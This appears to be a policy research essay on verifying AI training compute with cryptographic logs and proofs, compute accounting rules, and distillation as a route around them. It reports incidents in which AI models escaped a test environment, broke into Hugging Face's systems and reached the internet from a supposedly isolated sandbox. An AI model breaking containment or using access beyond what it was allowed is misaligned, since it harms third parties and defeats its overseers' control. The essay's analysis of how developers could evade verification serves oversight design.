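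A 2015 case shows why that refusal matters. Chrome did not yet require companies to log most certificates when Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs, and a second search by Symantec found another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for site names that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, or Chrome might warn users away from sites that used unlogged ones.

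The system relies on browsers to check certificates at every visit. It also relies on website owners to watch the logs for certificates they didn't request, because a logged certificate can still be fraudulent. An AI model's weights run on any suitable computer without such checks, whether or not they appear in a log.

### Proof-gated deployment

A government could try to create the equivalent of the browser by allowing developers to deploy only models with a valid proof of training. Before hosting a model, a cloud company would hash its weights and compare the hash with the final commitment in the log. Customers could also demand proof that the committed weights had produced a particular answer. Such proofs exist for smaller models, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the time to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model at about 15 minutes, so they would suit occasional checks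 better than ordinary use.

The rule would remove much of the commercial reason to hide a run, because a developer could not lawfully sell the resulting model. It would probably work best against companies that make their money from public products. A state that wanted a model for its own military or intelligence services would not need to pass the check.

Companies also use models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (employees using models for practical work), and external deployment. A rule that applied only to external deployment would not cover the first two. A developer could use an unlogged model to write code or do research for years without presenting it to anyone who would ask for a proof. OpenAI also describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.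 A check at external deployment would not have examined that model while it remained inside the company.

Internal use of a model can cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the breach as inadvertent and attributes it to models that OpenAI was testing without their usual safeguards. A rule on deployment would not have applied to that test.

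Extending the rule to internal use would not be enough by itself. Cloud companies could enforce it on their own servers, but a developer with its own data centre would be checking its own compliance. An inspector would have to know the data centre existed and see what was running there.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quoted the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anyone who says the pause held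 is making a negative claim, that OpenAI did not train these models between two dates.

Anyone trying to prove this claim would first have to settle what it covers. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply only to inference (running a finished model) or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, training without tools, such as ordinary pretraining, could have continued. The announcement of the restart does not show which reading is correct. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as having resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", with no mention of pretraining.

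OpenAI's previous pause was also narrower than the halt in model development that Condon describes as following the Hugging Face attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that, while smaller-scale training continued.

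The dates are uncertain too. Condon places the September decision a few hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. OpenAI later said that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. Both could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and paused its other work five days later. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed. These accounts rely on OpenAI's own statements.

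A cryptographic log could have settled some of this. Suppose OpenAI had been recording a run as a chain of hashes, and a verifier had signed the latest link, for step t, on 20 September. The signature would show that the first t steps had already taken place and would fix the weights at that point. On 1 October, the verifier would publish a new random number, which OpenAI would use to set the order of the training data from step t + 1 onwards. Nobody could have computed those steps earlier, because nobody knew the order. A proof that step t + 1 started from the weights fixed on 20 September would then show that the logged run had not advanced between those dates. The verifier would still have to check later steps, in case OpenAI replaced the weights after the restart.

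This would improve on a press statement by giving outsiders reliable dates for the pause in a particular run. It can't yet be done for the training that OpenAI reported resuming, because the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not cover reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect version could not show that OpenAI had stopped training the model. On 20 September, the company could have copied the weights to another cluster and continued training the copy. The original run would have stopped, and every proof about it would still have been valid. OpenAI could also have started a new run from scratch, or trained another model that it did not count among its "most capable". Nothing in these news reports suggests that it did any of this, and a false statement would have been risky because employees could have exposed it. That risk is a reason to believe OpenAI, but it depends on how many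 people would have known, and a cryptographic proof would not strengthen it.

### The premises that physical measures can remove

The two-worlds argument applies only to a verifier with no other channel of information. Another channel helps if what it shows is likely to differ between the worlds. Let d be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any particular finding. Then for any rule the verifier might use to decide,

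α + β ≥ 1 − d

With the prover's messages alone, d is zero and the errors add up to 1, as before. Suppose instead that 50 employees know about the hidden run and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If nobody makes false reports, a verifier who never accuses an honest prover would still miss the run about 36 percent of the time. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a developer would choose loyal staff for a secret project. Baker and colleagues similarly say that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

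Baker and colleagues list six possible channels: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. However, they expect that developers could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances considerably. Even a working tap or power meter on the first machine would show the same readings in both worlds, because the second machine is in another building.

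The argument also requires that an unrecorded machine can exist and run. If the verifier knew where every suitable chip was and what each had run, world B would be impossible. Proofs of work and memory can keep a known machine too busy to run anything else, but they give no information about a machine the verifier doesn't know about. To find such machines, the verifier needs records of chip production and sales, and inspections to find chips missing from those records.

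Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to support a negative claim with physical evidence. Chips save snapshots of the weights they hold, and inspectors compare a sample of the snapshots with the developer's training records. If the checks succeed, the verifier can conclude with a stated probability that the developer has not used machine-learning chips for a rule-breaking run above a given size.

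In Shavit's proposal, the developer also has to establish a negative claim about the verifier, which checks the training records on a computing cluster. To know that its secrets will not leak from the cluster, the developer has to verify that the cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage.

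## Computation spent around the proven run

People use "total training compute" for at least four different amounts:

- **The final run:** the operations in the one long run that produced a model's pretrained weights.
- **One model:** everything that went into a released model. This includes later training and, under some rules, generated data and preparatory experiments.
- **One developer:** everything a company spent on research and training over a period, including models it never released.
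- **A set of chips:** every operation those chips performed, including answering users' questions and running other customers' work.

The compute used in the final run is part of the model's total, which is part of the developer's total. The compute done on a set of chips does not fit into this sequence, because a developer can rent chips in several data centres and a data centre can serve several developers.

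Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a running counter that lets a proof bound the final run's compute, if the specification is correct and the network tap confirms the number of steps.

To bound the compute for one model, the developer can prove each stage of training separately, link the stages, and add up their compute. Each stage after the first must start from weights with the same hash as the final weights of the previous stage. The total covers every stage that changed the weights if the first stage starts from random weights generated with a public seed and the proofs leave no gap in which the developer could swap in another model. It still excludes compute that contributed to the model in other ways, such as compute used to generate training data with another model.

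Proofs give only a lower bound on a developer's total compute, because the log may leave out some runs. The simplest upper bound for a set of chips is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed and the time available. Proofs can account for part of that capacity but cannot reduce it.

### Work outside the final run

Before an expensive run, developers train small models of several sizes to predict how a large one will perform. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission, places these scaling experiments about two to six weeks before the main run. Developers also search for good settings, such as the learning rate. Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings takes 125 runs. If each uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, the search adds 12.5 percent.

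Suppose training becomes unstable at step 60,000 and the team restarts from a copy saved at step 50,000. The chips performed the 10,000 abandoned steps, but those steps did not produce the final weights. The network tap would count them, so an honest developer would have to declare them. If the developer instead abandons the whole run and starts again, a proof of the second run need not cover the first.

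Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of computation. The model generates answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If a developer generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten, generating the answers takes 77 percent of the compute.

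The share of compute spent outside training can be much higher. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so a counter that covered only training would record less than 0.2 percent of the total.

The scores often come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training it takes compute, but its weights are not part of the released model.

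Later fine-tuning varies widely in size, and even a small amount can noticeably change what a model can do. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or 1 percent of its pretraining. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that later training took about 20 percent of the compute budget. One round of preference training for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took only about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, but raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

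### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Adding the training compute brought the total for research and development to $5 billion.

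Epoch then estimated the cost of the runs that produced OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values from these ranges give roughly $400 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. All the runs together came to about $500 million, or 10 percent of research and development compute spending. If the research cost had been spread over four years instead of two, the share would be about 7 percent.

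Two smaller Chinese companies later provided better spending data when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models had cost to train:

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training |
|---|---|---|
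| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

"Final training" here includes pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning of the released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models and similar work.

The percentages are imprecise because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid per hour for them. They ran 50,000 simulations with different values for these assumptions. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model called Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending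 on Hailuo.

The estimates also measure spending, and experiments probably perform fewer operations per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between tests. If final runs used chips at 35 percent of peak speed and experiments at 15 percent (the ends of the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining), final runs would account for about 20 percent of OpenAI's FLOP, compared with 9.6 percent of its spending. At MiniMax, they would account for about 41 percent of FLOP, compared with 22.6 percent of spending. Final runs would still use less than half the compute at both companies.

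These figures may not describe current practice. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and it could divide that money very differently.

### How the rules count

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) says that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

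The guidelines let providers leave out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. The same exclusion seems to cover an abandoned pretraining run if the developer did not reuse its weights or data. Providers can also leave out safety tests and the training of reward models.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its definition does not mention experiments or generated data.

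*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count that includes everything a developer spends on a project before the final system, except free public resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The table compares this proposal with the two laws.

| Work | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
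| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's later training of the model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |

Erben and colleagues agree with the Commission on abandoned runs. They argue that such runs contribute to general progress in the field, much as earlier published research does, and recommend counting only the final run. Casper and colleagues worry that narrow rules let developers hide large parts of a project. They want developers to submit an itemised account, with an explanation and calculation of each activity's compute, so that an auditor can check what was left out and why.

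The broader count also requires a regulator to decide how to attribute shared computation. If one search for good settings informs three models, the regulator could count it once, count it three times or divide it among them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some such ambiguity is inevitable. A limit on the developer's total would avoid the problem, because the search would count once.

Both laws apply their thresholds to each model separately. A developer could train three unrelated models with 9×10^24 FLOP each, and none would cross the European threshold of 10^25, although together they would use 2.7×10^25. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European guidelines define a single model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run and including the provider's later work on that model.

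The guidelines have a separate test for another company that modifies the model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that added 9×10^24 FLOP would stay below it, whereas the original developer would have to include the same work in the model's total.

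The European count is also less exact than a cryptographic counter. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider could report 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17×10^25. Providers may calculate it from the model's design or from the chips they used. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods in 23 cases and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

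Such differences arise partly because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate values and recalculating them later. The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated operations. A counter based on the model's specification could also omit them, but a meter on the chips would record them.

The European threshold may change. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to review it that year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. The rule would then cover fewer models, but the same computation would count toward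 the threshold.

### A log with a proof for every entry

Suppose a developer keeps the following log for one year. The figures are invented, and each entry has a valid proof of its compute.

| Logged work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling experiments | 0.6 | No |
| Search for settings | 0.5 | No |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 1.9 | No |
| Final pretraining run | 6.0 | Yes |
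| Reinforcement learning, including rollouts | 1.2 | Yes |
| Reward model | 0.1 | No |
| Later fine-tuning | 0.2 | Yes |
| **Total logged** | **10.5** | **7.4** |

The final run used 6×10^24 FLOP. Under the European rules, the model's total is 7.4×10^24, below the threshold of 10^25. If a regulator counted every entry, as Casper and colleagues propose, the total would be 1.05×10^25, above the threshold. The proofs establish the size of each entry, so they are equally valid whichever entries the law counts.

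The verifier can also test some of the labels. If the developer had secretly continued the "abandoned" run, the linked hashes would show that the final run started from its weights. The verifier cannot tell from the hashes whether the team learned something useful from the abandoned run.

The seven proofs show only that the developer used at least 1.05×10^25 FLOP that year. The verifier might also learn that the developer has 2,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.5×10^25 FLOP in a year, which leaves about 1.5×10^25 unexplained. The developer might have used that capacity to answer users' questions or left it idle, but it would also be enough for an unlogged training run above the European threshold. The developer might also have rented other chips, so its total could exceed 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

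### Does a cap on the final run make experiments irrelevant?

A regulator whose rule concerns the size of one model might reasonably ignore experiments and cap only the final run. If a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, the weights are the same whether it abandoned two earlier runs or two hundred. The regulator would need to know about later training, but not about every earlier test.

Experiments can still make a model more capable without making it larger. If they help a developer halve the compute needed for a given level of performance, a model trained at the cap will perform as well as one that previously needed twice as much. Erben and colleagues similarly note that fixed thresholds cover increasingly capable models as training methods improve. The cap would still limit the model's compute, but a regulator would have to lower the cap over time to limit what the model could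 do.

A cap on final runs is poorly suited to slowing research. If final training takes 10 percent of a developer's compute spending, halving that training frees only 5 percent, and the developer can use the freed chips for more experiments. The cap might slow progress somewhat if developers need very large runs to check that their small-scale results still hold. But they could keep looking for better methods, and Denain and Wu point out that competitors who learn which methods work can copy the results for much less money.

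Capping every run, including experiments, would not solve this problem. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, a developer could carry out 1,000 runs of 9×10^23 FLOP and use 9×10^26 FLOP in total. A government that wanted to slow research would have to limit the developer's combined compute, and might also have to look beyond pretraining. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use pretraining thresholds as their example but say that future agreements may need to focus on later training or on running finished models.

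A company's total compute can grow even when its final training run does not. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. Yet Epoch's spending figures imply that OpenAI's compute budget, including the cost of serving users, grew from about $7 billion in 2024 to about $17 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5.

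## Hidden pretraining and distillation

A large model can pass on much of its ability to a smaller one. A developer could therefore train a large model without logging it, use it to improve a small one, and give the regulator a valid proof of the small run. The proof would give the correct number of operations for that run, but part of the released model's ability would come from computation outside the log. The large model can contribute through the small model's starting weights or its training data.

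### Starting weights

The hash that a prover publishes before training fixes the starting weights w₀, but does not show where they came from. Pretraining normally starts from random numbers, but a developer could first train a model of the same shape with 10^26 FLOP without logging the run. It could then commit to those weights as w₀ and train them for another 10^23 FLOP exactly as the specification requires. Every step would pass verification, and the running counter would end at about a thousandth of the compute used to train the model.

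A verifier might test whether the starting model behaves like an untrained one, but a developer could pass this test with a trained model by replacing only its last layer with random numbers. An untrained language model gives every token in its vocabulary nearly the same probability. With 128,000 possible tokens, its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token) is about ln(128,000), or 11.8, far higher than a well-trained model's. The trained model with a random last layer would also guess badly at first, but a short period of training could restore it because the other layers would have kept what they had learned.

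Statistical checks on the weights themselves have a similar weakness. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that such checks are loose enough for a prover to pick a "random" start close to the weights it wants to reach. In the extreme case, the prover declares the finished weights as the start and does no training.

### Deriving the start from a seed

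Choi and colleagues' remedy is to take the choice of starting weights away from the prover. The prover hashes every item in its dataset and combines the results into a seed:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data items and r is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses. One public generator expands s into the starting weights, and another expands it into the order of the data. The verifier can repeat both calculations from the hashes alone and compare the results with what the prover declared.

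Including the data in the seed also blocks a second attack, in which a prover who knows the current weights composes a batch of text to push them in a chosen direction. Changing a single character of the data changes both the starting weights and the data order, so a prover composing a batch cannot know what the weights will be when the model trains on it.

The prover can still try many values of r, but this hardly helps. Suppose it wants only the signs of 100 particular weights to match those of a hidden model. A random initialization matches all 100 signs with probability 2^−100. Trying all 2^32 values of r raises the chance to about 2^−68, or one in 3×10^20. The prover could get more seeds by making small changes to the data, but it would need around 2^100 of them to match just 100 of a real model's billions of weights in sign.

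A subtler attack would be to search for random starting weights that honest training on a different dataset would turn into the hidden model's weights. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument, not a proof, that this is infeasible for ordinary neural networks. Swapping units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements, or about 10^158. Common initialization and training methods favor none of these arrangements, so training is equally likely to end in any of them. If they lie far apart, the chance of landing near one particular set of weights is tiny. The argument fails for some degenerate datasets and for a model with a single linear layer, where training from any start leads to nearly the same weights. Neither exception resembles a language model.

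With this seed, a verifier can conclude that the recorded run began from scratch. In the June 2026 design for proving frontier pretraining, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the starting weights' origin as an unfinished upgrade. That proof still needs a public record of the initialisation settings, an exact definition of the random sampler, and fixed rules for number formats and for storing the weights as bytes. These look easier to supply than the missing proof of backpropagation.

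The seed does not rule out several other training histories. The free number r lets developers repeat an experiment with different seeds, and they may keep only one of the runs. A prover could also start honestly and switch to a different model partway through. Choi and colleagues simulated this by joining two runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model halfway through training. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the data recorded before the join. Artificial checkpoints inserted to smooth the change also failed the memorisation test. But the verifier needs the actual weights and data to run these tests, and a zero-knowledge scheme is meant to keep both secret.

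The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning because the model generates its training data during training, so there is no complete dataset to derive a seed from. Even in ordinary pretraining, the seed depends on the data but doesn't restrict what the data contains, which could include text written by another model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate and widely used method and says frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

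Suppose a developer secretly uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model with a trillion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, explanations and code, which takes about 2×10^23 FLOP. The developer mixes this text into a dataset of 10 trillion tokens and uses 3×10^24 FLOP to train a student model with 50 billion parameters on it.

| Computation | FLOP | Covered by the student's proof? |
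|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1×10^26 | No |
| Generating the text | 2×10^23 | No |
| Training the student | 3×10^24 | Yes |

The student's proof covers about 3 percent of the computation in the table. The proof is still correct, and the student's training compute is well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European guidelines would require the developer to add the compute for generating the text, but that would raise the total to only 3.2×10^24 FLOP.

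Inspecting the student's run more closely would not reveal whether a teacher model generated the training data. If human experts had written exactly the same 100 billion tokens, the dataset would have the same hash, every training step would give the same result, and the final weights would be identical. A proof of training links the weights to the data but does not establish how the data was produced.

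The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. If the teacher ran during the student's training, an accurate specification would have to include it, and the network tap might record its traffic. The developer can avoid both by calculating the probabilities in advance and committing to them as part of the dataset.

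### How much ability passes to the student

The more the student gains from the teacher, the more the proof misleads a regulator. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured this gain by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) from three commercial models. For comparison, another copy was trained only on questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged over three repetitions.

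| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

Adding the traces raised the student's score on the school problems by about 50 points over training on questions and answers alone. On the harder competition problems, the gain was only one to five points. The original model scored so low that some of the improvement probably came from learning the expected answer format.

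Results for software tool use are similarly mixed. *AgentBrew* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to prepare training data for a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average accuracy on tasks in GitHub, Notion and Postgres rose from 8.7 to 20.2 percent, and on Notion tasks it matched a 32-billion-parameter model trained by the same method. If there were about 25 tasks for each service, as the scores suggest, the smaller model solved only about nine more tasks than before. Another 14-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.5 million synthetic examples, solved none of the tasks, so a large amount of synthetic data does not guarantee a better student model.

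Some abilities do not transfer at all without further training. *DreamingGoose* (2026) describes using distillation to convert standard language models into a different kind of network. After the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter student's top choice for a token matched the teacher's 78 percent of the time on the text used for distillation, but only 54 percent on other text. The student had not learned to look up information given earlier in a passage, which its teacher could do to some extent. Separate training later taught this skill in two of three attempts. The change of network makes this a harder case than teaching a smaller model of the same type.

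These scores do not measure how much training compute the teacher saved the student. To measure that, researchers would have to train another student without the teacher's outputs and see how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. If the student in the worked example would otherwise have needed 6×10^24 FLOP, the teacher halved the compute it needed. That would matter to a regulator, but it would not make the student equivalent to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

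A teacher model can also improve a student without changing its weights. *D-Skill* (2026) turns a stronger model's methods into written instructions that a weaker model reads as it works. On spreadsheet tasks, instructions from GPT-5.6 Terra closed 84 percent of the performance gap between Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The student did no training in this process, so a proof of training would not cover the improvement. A regulator concerned about the finished product would have to examine the instructions supplied with the model as well as its weights.

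### Disputes over closed models

Several companies and governments have argued since 2025 about distillation from closed models, whose owners sell access to outputs but keep the weights secret. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the United States House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect outputs systematically.

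Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that month of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It argued that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in "a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently.

Training on even 16 million exchanges would add little to the measured compute. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Training the 50-billion-parameter student on all of them would take about 9.6×10^21 FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the compute used in its training run.

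The dispute widened in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* attributes his claim to information held by the American authorities. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

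In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say distillation considerably shortened development and reduced spending on training. China's commerce ministry replied that such charges had no "factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The same article describes a new Anthropic report claiming that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude and later trained Kimi on the answers.

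In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and that Z.ai did not immediately respond.

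The accusers are the accused companies' competitors or those competitors' home government, so their claims about motive and benefit need independent support. Anthropic has direct evidence of which accounts sent requests and what Claude answered, but it cannot tell from its logs how another company used the answers or how much they improved that company's models.

Anthropic could give a verifier hashes of the answers it had sent to suspicious accounts. As part of a proof of training, an accused developer could then use non-membership proofs to show that its committed dataset contained no exact copies of those answers. But changing one word in an answer changes its hash, so a developer who had lightly rewritten the answers would also pass.

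### A proof for every parent model

A regulator could try to close these gaps by demanding a proof for every model that contributed to the final one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a version of this for reinforcement learning. If a trained reward model scores the answers, its training run has a separate commitment, and the main run's specification refers to that commitment. They recommend starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as writing a program that must pass tests, partly because these tasks don't need a reward model.

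The same method could cover a declared teacher. The developer would prove the teacher's training, then prove that the teacher's committed weights generated the text in the student's dataset. The second proof would be very slow with present methods. At the reported 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and assuming each pass could check 2,000 tokens, 100 billion tokens would take about 1,400 years on one such system. The developer could prove a random sample instead, but the teacher in the example is about 77 times larger than that model, so each pass would take longer to prove.

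A developer that distils someone else's closed model cannot supply these proofs, because it does not have the teacher's training records. The teacher's owner would have to publish a proof and sign the teacher's outputs, but it has little reason to do this for a competitor. A developer that took the outputs covertly would not ask the owner for either.

Each teacher has its own starting weights and data, so the chain of proofs continues backwards until it reaches something that needs no further proof. For weights, the seed protocol provides an endpoint, since random starting weights don't come from an earlier model. Data has no such endpoint, because a hash fixes the text but does not show whether a person or a model wrote it. A dishonest developer can describe its hidden teacher's outputs as text that it bought or collected, and every later proof will still be valid.

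Web text makes a strict rule unworkable even for honest developers. Recent pages contain text from many models, usually without a label, and a developer who copies a page cannot get a training proof from the owner of an unknown model. If the rule counted the full training compute of every model that wrote any of the student's data toward the student's total, a few stray pages from a 10^26 FLOP model would put almost any student above the European threshold.

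The regulator might therefore allow a small share of undocumented model text, say 1 percent. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, as much as all the teacher's text in the worked example and about three times the estimate for Anthropic's 16 million exchanges. An allowance large enough to cover the model text in ordinary web pages could also be large enough to cover deliberate distillation.

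Old data offers a better end to the chain. If an archive published the hash of its collection before a teacher existed, the collection cannot contain that teacher's outputs. A developer could train a student on such a collection and prove that every document came from it, but the training data would contain nothing about later events. The hidden teacher could still improve the student if the developer used it to select which of the old documents to train on, even though it wrote none of them.

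### Looking for a teacher's traces

Where records are missing, investigators can look for signs of a teacher model in the student model's behaviour. After the release of Moonshot's K3, users shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it does not show whether Moonshot collected them deliberately or copied web pages where other people had posted them. A developer can also delete such statements from the data before training, so their absence from a model's answers would prove little.

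Memorised text might give stronger evidence. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that if a teacher can recite its private training data, a student trained on its outputs will be exposed to some of that data. The teacher's owner could then search the student for unpublished passages from the data. A long exact match would be hard to explain by chance, although a leak of the original data could also produce one.

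Comparing the two models' predictions is less conclusive, because unrelated models also agree on many easy words. Investigators would need to know how often comparable models agree without distillation. The figures in *DreamingGoose* suggest that the comparison would work best on the text used for distillation, which a dishonest developer would be unlikely to hand over.

The data itself is another place to look. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow a prover to show that a public classifier flags less than a stated fraction of the committed dataset, by running the classifier on a random sample inside the proof. With a classifier for machine-written text, this could limit how much of it the dataset contained. The required sample follows from a standard statistical bound:

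n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

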